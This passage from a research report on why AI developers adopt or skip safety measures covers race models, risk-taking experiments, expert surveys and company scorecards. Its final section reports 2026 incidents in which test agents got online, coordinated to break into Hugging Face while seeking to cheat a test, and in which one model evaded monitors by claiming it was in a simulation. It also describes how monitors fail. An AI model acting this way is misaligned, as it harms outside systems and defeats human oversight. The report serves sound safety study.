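Some of these models have safe equilibria. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose complete safety if the importance of skill (µ) is at least the enmity between teams (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n). In the model of Jensen and colleagues, rivals who face little or no safety tax stay careful even when evenly matched.

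Fear of a shared disaster can also restrain competitors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but it is possible only while the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge. Suppose profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both firms raced and by 15 percent if both kept pace with safety knowledge. Each would be better off if both kept pace, provided that racing carried a disaster risk equivalent to more than 5 percent a year.

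Two firms may race even when both would do better by pacing, since each might do better still by pulling ahead alone. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the risk is high, only pacing is an equilibrium, so no law is needed to make the firms pace, although they still ignore the harm to everyone else.

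Restraint also requires each firm to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build up a bigger lead before its rival responds. In their model, unlike in *Racing to the Precipice*, openness about capabilities makes the race safer, because firms can react to each other over time instead of choosing once.

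Competition can make firms release an AI system too early or wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that decide whether to release a system now or test it first. If the probability that the technology is unsafe is fairly low, the advantage of being first can cause a race to the bottom, with firms releasing earlier than would maximise their joint profit. If the probability is higher, each firm may hold back, hoping the other will release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. If it is higher still, neither firm releases early, and competition makes no difference. A race to the bottom is more likely when the first firm gains a large market share and when the two technologies are similar.

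### Better techniques and larger safety budgets

Competition limits a developer's safety budget, which is how much cost, delay or lost usefulness it will accept for safety. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes these budgets mostly in terms of the time available for safety work. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years, and action by the US government might allow one to three. A leading company that used up its lead on safety work would have two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company has only limited computing power.

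An earlier model by Buck Shlegeris weighed pressure on a company against the inconvenience of a technique. His *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, published by Redwood Research in June 2026, separates two ways to reduce risk. Researchers can improve the techniques so that developers get more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or someone can get the developer to accept a greater loss. For example, if a company will accept a 4 percent slowdown, that might be enough to monitor half of its internal AI agents. The company could then monitor all of them if researchers halved the slowdown caused by the monitor, or if it accepted an 8 percent slowdown.

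Whether the company would spend the money this way depends on its motives. Shlegeris describes a "rushed reasonable developer" that shares the safety researcher's beliefs and values but is under pressure. For example, it might have a competitor a year behind and think that letting the competitor catch up would be disastrous. This developer chooses whatever reduces risk most for the cost, so it will use a better technique. It will also spend more on safety if it gets further ahead, so even research on making its models more capable can increase its safety budget, although advances spread to rivals, which weakens this effect.

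Under "limited political will", the developer gives the risk a much lower priority, and people who care about it have to press for each concession. The outcome can still be efficient if those people know which measures work and can choose what to ask for. Employees who threaten to resign are sometimes able to choose in this way.

A safety budget can also shrink when techniques improve. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the three companies kept to the same speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit. Most of the benefit remains, which supports the sceptic, but a common speed limit, chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff, would reduce the probability to 6 percent. *Safeguarding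 the Safeguards* (2023) describes a worse possibility, a "dangerous valley" in which better alignment makes a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society to benefit.

### Why outside pressure can produce visible measures

A developer that adopts safeguards to satisfy other people will choose the least burdensome ones that satisfy them. If those people cannot tell which measures work, the developer has little reason to choose the effective ones. Suppose monitoring its internal agents would slow a company down by 4 percent and make a disaster 2 percentage points less likely, while publishing a long report on its public chatbot would slow it down by 1 percent and make a disaster 0.1 percentage points less likely. If either would end the criticism, the company will publish the report. It would make the same choice if monitoring slowed it down by only 2 percent,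 because the report would still slow it down less.

Shlegeris warns that the motivation to reduce risk can be diverted into "safety theater" or unrelated problems. In his examples, employees may be angry about something that matters little, and outside assessors have to concentrate on risks they can explain to their audience. He adds that legislators who require particular safeguards have to choose them in advance, prefer ones that inspectors can verify, and face lobbying over the details.

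A law that limited the total risk a developer may impose would avoid this in principle, because the developer would look for the cheapest way to actually reduce risk. Shlegeris thinks such a law is unlikely to work. He expects companies to run perhaps a 10 or 20 percent risk of AI takeover each year, which regulators would find insane if they believed it. If a company officially assessed its risk as below a legal limit, he would suspect the assessment.

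Shlegeris's argument rests on reasoning about motives, not on data about which safeguards companies choose. It gives researchers a reason to consider more than cost, because companies may ignore a cheap technique but use a more expensive one that outsiders can check and that still works when applied without enthusiasm. He prefers AI control, which aims to prevent a model from doing serious damage even if it is trying to, partly because outsiders can test it more reliably than a model's goals. He still thinks a few people inside AI companies could reduce the risk a good deal with cheap techniques, but he now puts more weight than before on getting companies to accept larger costs.

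## Experiments on racing and risk-taking

Race models predict what rational players would do, but people may behave differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in an online game that 340 participants completed.

### A race between two players

The game matched each participant with a stranger. Both played companies in a race for "technological supremacy", and the instructions did not mention AI. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice for that round. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid better at once, in currency units worth 2 pence each:

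| Player's choice | Pay if the opponent plays Safe | Pay if the opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units (£2), and tied players split the prize.

Each Unsafe choice added to a player's risk of a setback, which was

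cap × (rounds played Unsafe / all rounds)

The cap was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner or tied player who suffered a setback lost everything earned in the race. A player who finished behind faced no such risk and kept the pay from the rounds.

Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and the cap is 90 percent. Two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins outright and earns 110.4 units, but has a 10 percent chance of losing them, so the average payoff is 99.4 units. Playing Unsafe in all nine rounds would bring only 12.2 units on average. Under these rules, a player could therefore gain by taking slightly more risk than a careful opponent, but not by taking risks in every round.

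### A higher personal risk made no measurable difference

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. Players whose risk could reach 90 percent did not play Unsafe significantly less often than players whose risk could reach 60 percent. Attitudes to risk did not predict Unsafe play either. The experimenters measured these attitudes by having each participant pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70.

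| Cap on the risk | Participants | Unsafe choices from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Under the 60 percent cap, a winner who played Unsafe at the average rate had about a 33 percent chance of losing everything. Under the 90 percent cap the chance was about 51 percent, but people took no more care. This is some evidence against the view that developers will become careful once enough of the harm falls on them.

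Theory predicts a big difference. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model of the game, in which players tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs this model and reports that, at the model's main setting, Unsafe play falls from 98 percent under the 60 percent cap to 2 percent under the 90 percent cap. The model comes closer to the real players when its simulated players have only a weak tendency to copy and much of their behaviour is random.

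Players under the 10 percent cap did choose Unsafe more often. The difference was significant in a simple comparison but not in the regressions. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing the earlier results, and the three groups played in different months and came from different places. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. Comparisons between the caps, including the null result, are therefore less reliable than if players had been randomly assigned to a cap.

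### Responding to the opponent

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han used regressions to look for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They had not planned the regressions in advance, so the findings are exploratory.

The clearest pattern was that people played Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. The coefficient was 0.607 (p = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8. If a player who had just played Safe and was in an about average position had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the opponent, the chance would be about 65 percent after an Unsafe move. The experimenters had preregistered a type of regression that allows each pair to have its own general level of Unsafe play. In a regression of that type, the coefficient was only 0.282 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), and the same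 player's chance would rise from 50 to 57 percent.

Position in the race also mattered, but the evidence is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048). This result was no longer statistically significant when the regression left out the player's round 1 choice. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

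Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the effect of position to a fear of falling behind, but the experiment's rules could explain it more simply. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe for the higher pay at no risk. In the real race, unlike in the experiment, a developer that is behind can still cause an accident.

The regressions explain little of the variation between decisions, and they do not establish that one player's move caused the next. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition increased Unsafe play. To measure that, the experimenters would have needed a comparison group of participants who each developed the technology without a rival.

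In this game, a player's risk-taking could harm only that player, not opponents or bystanders. The experiment therefore tests how developers might respond to risks to themselves but leaves out harm to others, whereas in race models such as Gan's a catastrophe hits every company. People might be more careful if their choices endangered strangers, or less careful if the strangers bore most of the loss. Either result would be more informative about AI than the present one.

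### Contests with more rivals

Other researchers have varied the competition itself. In *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, Spadoni and Potters (2018) gave each of 178 participants 100 boxes per round and let them decide how many to collect. Most boxes held a green chip, which helped to win a prize of 1,000 units. One held a red chip, which destroyed all the green chips a participant had collected and cost 50 units. Someone who collected 40 boxes therefore had a 40 percent chance of getting the red chip.

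Participants competed in groups of two or eight. In some groups the player with the most green chips always won, while in others the chips worked like lottery tickets. The average number of boxes collected was:

| Rule for winning | Two players | Eight players |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 36.3 | 34.8 |
| Most chips wins | 37.7 | 51.0 |

Adding rivals made participants take more risks only when the best performer was certain to win. Game theory predicted that risk-taking would also rise under the lottery rule, from 25 boxes to 38, but it did not. Participants never saw their rivals' choices, so they could not have been copying them. The result suggests that the number of AI developers matters less if several can profit at once, as they do now, than if the leader takes the whole market.

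Spadoni and Potters also found that people who described themselves as prone to take risks collected more boxes. The race game may have shown no effect of risk attitudes because a single choice among six gambles is a poor measure of them. The temperament of the people who run a developer could therefore still matter.

Researchers have also studied professional athletes, who compete for much larger prizes. In biathlon, skiing fast just before a shooting round gains time but makes missed shots more likely. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) found that biathletes skied this stretch faster when more rivals were close to them. Athletes who liked risk took more risks in general, but accounting for this did not change the effect of competition.

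Weightlifters have to announce how much they will try to lift, which makes their risk-taking easy to measure. Genakos and Pagliero, in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found that those just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. In an earlier version, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, risk-taking increased from first place to sixth and then decreased. If developers behaved similarly, a close second would be more dangerous than a company far behind, though the athletes, like the players in the laboratory, mostly endangered their own results.

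### Simulation games

Simulation games can include more of the politics. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise that a group of academics has been developing since 2019. Participants play states, such as the United States and China, and AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the games support the worry that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technology.

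A game of this kind is better at revealing moves that planners have overlooked than at measuring how often developers would skimp on safety. Its designers decide how fast capabilities grow, how many resources safety work takes and how likely an accident is, and these assumptions alone can produce a race. The players also know that nobody will be hurt.

Some exercises leave out the companies' decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players formed a simulated committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a government response. This can be useful practice for officials, but it provides little evidence about whether a developer would adopt a safeguard.

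Having AI models play the companies would be cheaper than using people, but the results would depend heavily on which model was used. Pham and colleagues had seven models play the race game of Fernández Domingos and Han. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. Individual models also varied less in their play than people did. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time.

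### From players to companies

Participants in the race game had two minutes for each decision and a few pounds at stake, whereas a frontier developer has months, and its managers hear from lawyers worried about liability, engineers who may resign, and a board that answers to investors. These influences could stop a company from hastily taking as much risk as a rival. Pressures within a company could also increase risk-taking, for example if investors demand growth or if the company promotes the managers who ship fastest. An experiment on individuals can't determine which effect is larger.

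The players in the experiment had no shareholders and nobody to report to, and more than half of their choices were still Unsafe. Investors seeking profits may add to the pressure on a developer, but people can behave recklessly in a race without them.

The players also knew far more about each other than developers do. After every round they saw the opponent's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. A developer sees when a rival releases a model, but it usually cannot see whether the rival monitors the agents its staff use. Skipping such a safeguard may therefore spread less among developers than releasing early, unless companies assume that their rivals are skipping it. The players could not sign an agreement or appeal to a regulator either. Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding commitments, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns in later experiments.

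The most useful change for studying the adoption problem would be to vary the alignment tax. In the race game, playing Safe always meant advancing half a step less and earning 1.4 units less. If players who gave up much less by playing Safe did so far more often, that would support the case for technical research. The prize would also need to change, because the smallest lead wins everything. Even if playing Unsafe once gained a player only a tenth of a step, that player would still beat an opponent who never did.

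### Whether buyers pay for safety

The race game has no customers, but a developer might recover the cost of a safety technique from buyers who prefer a safer product. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey that gives some indirect evidence. The median amount people said they would pay for an AI agent was $8.99 a month for help at work, $5 for help with personal finance and $2 for emotional support. People who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay something (an odds ratio of 1.52), but among those willing to pay, trust did not significantly predict the amount.

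Based on these figures, a trusted developer might win more customers without being able to charge each of them more. But the question was about trust in AI generally, and people who trust AI may differ from others in many other ways. The prices people say they would pay are also often unreliable, because they don't have to pay them.

Choice experiments come closer to a real purchase. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), respondents were shown two hypothetical AI plans six times, and each time could choose either plan or neither. The plans differed in price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Researchers can use these choices to estimate how much people would pay for privacy. Misalignment is harder to test this way, because customers often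 can't see it.

An experiment could use real money instead. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four AI assistants and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The experimenters then picked one assistant at random. Participants who had bid at least what it cost to provide could buy the subscription at that cost, and those who had bid less could not. Since the bid did not affect the price, participants did best by bidding what the subscription was worth to them.

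*PRISM-X* did not use these bids to study safety, but the same method would work with two versions of one assistant, one with an extra safeguard. The difference between the bids would be the premium for safety, which a developer could compare with the safeguard's cost. Participants would have to understand the safeguard and believe that it works, so a developer hoping to earn this premium would need a credible way to prove its claims. Businesses that buy AI on a large scale might pay more than individuals, since they have more to lose from a faulty agent and can hire experts to examine it.

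## Surveys and scorecards: what experts recommend and what developers do

Several groups of researchers have compared what AI companies publish about their safety work with experts' recommendations or with the companies' own promises. These comparisons provide more direct evidence about adoption than a laboratory game can, but they cover only what companies disclose.

### What experts recommend

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They invited 92 experts in April and May 2023, and 51 answered. About half of the respondents worked at AGI developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and most of the others came from universities, think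 tanks and non-profits.

The experts rated 50 practices on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Seven practices had the support of 98 percent:

- assessing a model's risks before release
- testing it for dangerous capabilities
- hiring outside red teams, who attack a system on purpose to find its flaws
- commissioning third-party audits of models
- restricting how people can use powerful models
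- monitoring models and their uses after release
- reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it

On average, 85 percent of respondents supported each practice, and a majority supported all but one of the 50. Notifying other developers before releasing a powerful model had the lowest average score, 0.4.

Staff of AGI developers were more supportive than other respondents, with an average score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. Developers therefore employ people who know about these practices and want them. But Schuett and colleagues chose experts with a record in AGI safety and governance rather than a cross-section of managers, so these people may not control the budget.

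The statements were also easy to agree with, since they mentioned no costs or deadlines and few details. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement. In a workshop held alongside the survey, participants named several obstacles to spreading good practices, including the pressure to race, the possibility that antitrust law could discourage cooperation between developers, and the risk that a company's records of the dangers it found could be used against it in court.

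A later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), asked 76 experts about 27 measures against four kinds of risk. The experts considered a wide range of the measures both effective and technically feasible.

The largest recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers risks rather than individual practices. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasoning, and can then revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks over the next five years. If organisations and governments added no new AI safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, only five risks remained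 above 10 percent. These figures are averages of opinions, and the experts could not check them against past catastrophes of this kind.

The experts rated competition between developers among the most severe risks in the study, with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 and a 16.6 percent chance of catastrophe. They assigned most of the responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies, but considered users and the public most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues conclude that incentives are misaligned, which is the externality problem described earlier.

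### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed up later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point when its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

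Scores ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI, with an average of 53 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies.

Companies scored highest on the commitment to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92 percent. Half of the companies made no models that generate audio or images and automatically got full marks, but the other eight averaged 84 percent.

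The worst-kept commitment was to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. These included Meta, which trains its own models, as well as some companies that mostly use other people's models and have few weights to protect. Anthropic was the only company whose documents mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats.

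Scores on individual indicators suggest that commercial value affects what companies do. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which helps sell the models. None earned the point for supporting initiatives that help citizens understand the technology, although a small initiative would cost a large company very little. Wang and colleagues add that some commitments were worded so vaguely that it was hard to say what would count as keeping them.

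### Promises made in Seoul

Twenty companies made stronger promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories. One of these, Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), still had none in June 2026.

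Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks that companies did publish, using criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do or to judge afterwards whether it had kept them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

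They also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on each criterion. The median framework scores 18 percent, so its company could gain 36 points by copying its competitors. The remaining 46 points would require commitments that no company has made yet.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses how well nine leading developers manage risk, whereas the scorecards above measure companies against their promises. The July 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a questionnaire, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weight each indicator.

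On a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0, the overall scores were:

| Developer | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that equals or exceeds human abilities. None scored above a D+. The graders also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting alternative.

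The evidence behind the grades is more useful for studying adoption than the grades themselves. Five companies reported testing their flagship models for abilities that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Four companies named outside groups that had tested their models before release. No company reported having independent experts check the accuracy and quality of its safety tests.

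None of the nine reported a human uplift trial on its current flagship either. Such a trial measures how much an AI helps people with a dangerous task, or a safe substitute for it, by comparing people who use the AI with people who don't. Anthropic had run these trials on Claude Opus 4.6 but not on its successor, Opus 4.7. The company had already concluded from other tests that Opus 4.7 needed strong safeguards against biological misuse, so skipping the trials was not necessarily careless.

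The timing of outside tests also varied. OpenAI reported that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after its own staff had begun using it widely. The index records that Meta's outside tests were complete before its staff began wide use, and it has no information on this for Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

### Transparency about models and agents

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main models. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The average was about 41, compared with 58 a year earlier.

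Part of this fall may come from changes to the index, which introduced new indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing, and the use and effects of their models. They usually published safety test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, though such overlap can inflate a model's score.

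The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in this index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If so, public rankings may bring companies up to an acceptable minimum but have little effect beyond that.

A company may test a model thoroughly but disclose little about the agents it builds with that model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) therefore examines products individually. For each of 30 widely used agents, it documents six categories of information, including safety, evaluation, and degree of autonomy.

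### What scorecards miss

When a company discloses nothing about a safeguard, an outsider cannot tell whether the safeguard is missing or only secret. Scorecards usually treat both cases the same. Security is the hardest area to judge, because a company that described its defences in full would help attackers. The Future of Life Institute did not try to grade how well companies protect their model weights, because too little information was public. The 17 percent average in the White House study therefore measures documented protection, and actual protection may be better.

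Scorecards may also overstate what companies do. The Future of Life Institute could not verify individual company claims, so it had to assume that official reports were true. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child exploitation.

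Scores can also change without any change in practice. The average score in the transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, largely because companies submitted reports containing information they had never published. Some of that information described practices they already had.

Some of the people behind the scorecards want more regulation. The Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, according to its web page *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. One of the seven graders, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which also campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies. These goals could make the grades harsher, but they have less effect on whether the index correctly records that a company has published a policy or named its testers. The grades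 are also not fully independent of the experts' recommendations, because two graders, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, answered the 2023 survey.

### Does cost predict use?

The table below compares eight measures. Support is the average score for the closest statement in Schuett and colleagues' survey, where the maximum is 2. The information on use comes from the Future of Life Institute's index, except for the information on protecting model weights, which comes from Wang and colleagues. The cost ratings are rough judgements, since companies rarely publish what a safeguard costs. "Low" means paperwork or modest payments, and "high" means specialist staff, extensive security or a delay.

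| Measure | Expert support, 2023 | Cost | Developers known to use it | Evidence up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for biological and chemical weapons abilities | 1.9 | High | 5 of 9: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | June 2026 |
| Testing by named outsiders before release | 1.8 | High | 4 of 9: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI | June 2026 |
| Independent review of the developer's own safety tests | 1.8 | Low | 0 of 9 | June 2026 |
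| Some documented protection of model weights | 1.6 | High | 5 of 16: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | December 2024 |
| Payments to outsiders who find flaws in the AI itself | 1.5 | Low | 4 of 9: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI | June 2026 |
| Outside tests finished before wide internal use | 1.0 | High | 1 of 9: Meta | June 2026 |
| Published whistleblower policy | Not rated | Low | 2 of 9: Anthropic, OpenAI | June 2026 |
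| Human uplift trial on the current flagship model | Not rated | High | 0 of 9 | June 2026 |

Some of the matches are loose. The survey's statement about third-party audits could mean either new tests by outsiders or a review of the developer's own tests, so a developer could claim to satisfy it with outside testing alone. The statement behind the row on internal use was only that developers should treat internal deployment like external deployment. Whistleblower protection was not one of the 50 practices, but a respondent suggested adding it.

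If cost were the main obstacle, developers would use cheap measures more than expensive ones. Among the nine companies in the index, known use averages 22 percent for cheap measures and 28 percent for expensive ones. The order reverses if independent review is counted as expensive, with averages of 33 percent for cheap measures and 22 percent for expensive ones. Independent review looks cheap next to the tests it checks, but it would also require a company to open its records to outsiders. Eight measures are too few to settle whether cost is the main obstacle.

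Individual measures are more informative. Publishing a whistleblower policy costs almost nothing, yet only two of the nine companies have done it, while more than twice as many pay specialists to test for weapons-related abilities. Staff who report problems under such a policy can embarrass the company, and outside reviewers can contradict its claims. Researchers cannot reduce these risks by making a technique more efficient.

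Paying for reports of flaws is also cheap. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on many different questions, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on all five of its biological test questions. Meta's programme covers only privacy and security flaws, such as ways to extract training data. xAI pays for reports of ordinary security flaws but explicitly excludes the behaviour of its models. It could extend its programme to cover that behaviour, so the exclusion is not due to the lack of a suitable technique.

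Use of safety measures varies more by company than by cost. Anthropic and OpenAI each appear in five rows of the table, Google DeepMind and Meta in four, and xAI in one. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai appear in none, but the White House study did not cover them, so they could not appear in the row on model weights. The leading companies might do more if the techniques were cheaper, but a company that has not adopted even the cheapest measures probably needs another reason to act.

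The scorecards don't show what that reason would be. Lack of money is an unlikely explanation for Alibaba, one of the world's largest technology companies. National rules may explain part of the pattern, since three of the four companies are Chinese. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese developers must file their algorithms with the government and pass security assessments, and that they may make fewer voluntary commitments because the state tells them what it expects. As of the July 2026 index, however, no binding national rule in China explicitly addressed the risks of frontier AI. Mistral, the fourth company, is French and had the lowest score of all.

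## Safeguards that existed but were not running: the 2026 testing incidents

Companies rarely disclose which safeguards they run on models still in testing. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest scores in the AI Safety Index, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. After these accidents, both companies published detailed accounts of which safeguards had been running.

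In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It intended them to work separately and without internet access, but many got online, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mostly looking for a way to cheat on the test. The break-in took place from 11 to 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Three days later, it found that its own agents were the attackers.

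OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found four incidents. The same outside partner had built all the tests involved, according to a later Anthropic assessment. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while publishing malicious software that 15 real systems installed. The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 more unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models in its own tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

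### Safeguards in use elsewhere

Chain-of-thought monitoring automatically checks a model's written reasoning for harmful plans or cheating. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its monitors already covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but were not running on the cybersecurity tests. The tests also lacked the protections of OpenAI's public products, such as standing instructions to the model and a second model that reviews risky actions.

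Both companies later checked whether safeguards they used elsewhere would have made a difference:

| Safeguard | Where the company used it | Estimated effect in the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring (August version) | Many training runs and most internal coding | Alert to staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI's product software and standing instructions | Public products | Up to a 100-fold or greater cut in the propensity to compromise infrastructure |
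| OpenAI's automatic review of risky actions | Its coding product | Warnings about most of the dangerous actions in each run examined |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity filters | Public models | All three main incidents blocked |
| Anthropic's filters for coding agents | Its coding product | Two of the three main incidents blocked |

The result for chain-of-thought monitoring may overstate how well it would have worked at the time. OpenAI had revised and expanded its monitoring by late August, and the monitors it had in early July might have raised the alarm later or not at all. METR did not check OpenAI's claims, which were outside the scope of its investigation. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that a monitor able to detect bad behaviour in one record may not raise useful alarms across millions. Suppose a monitor reads a million harmless records and wrongly flags one in a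 thousand. Staff would have to deal with 1,000 false alarms and could easily dismiss a real one among them.

The 100-fold reduction comes from preliminary experiments. OpenAI also launched tens of thousands of agents, and at that scale the reduction would still leave some risk. For example, if 2,000 agents would have attacked outside systems without the safeguard, 20 would still have done so with it.

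Anthropic also tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they classified the harm as not real based on the model's claims to be in a simulation. Wider coverage would not have solved that problem, so the technique itself needs more research.

### Warnings that OpenAI missed

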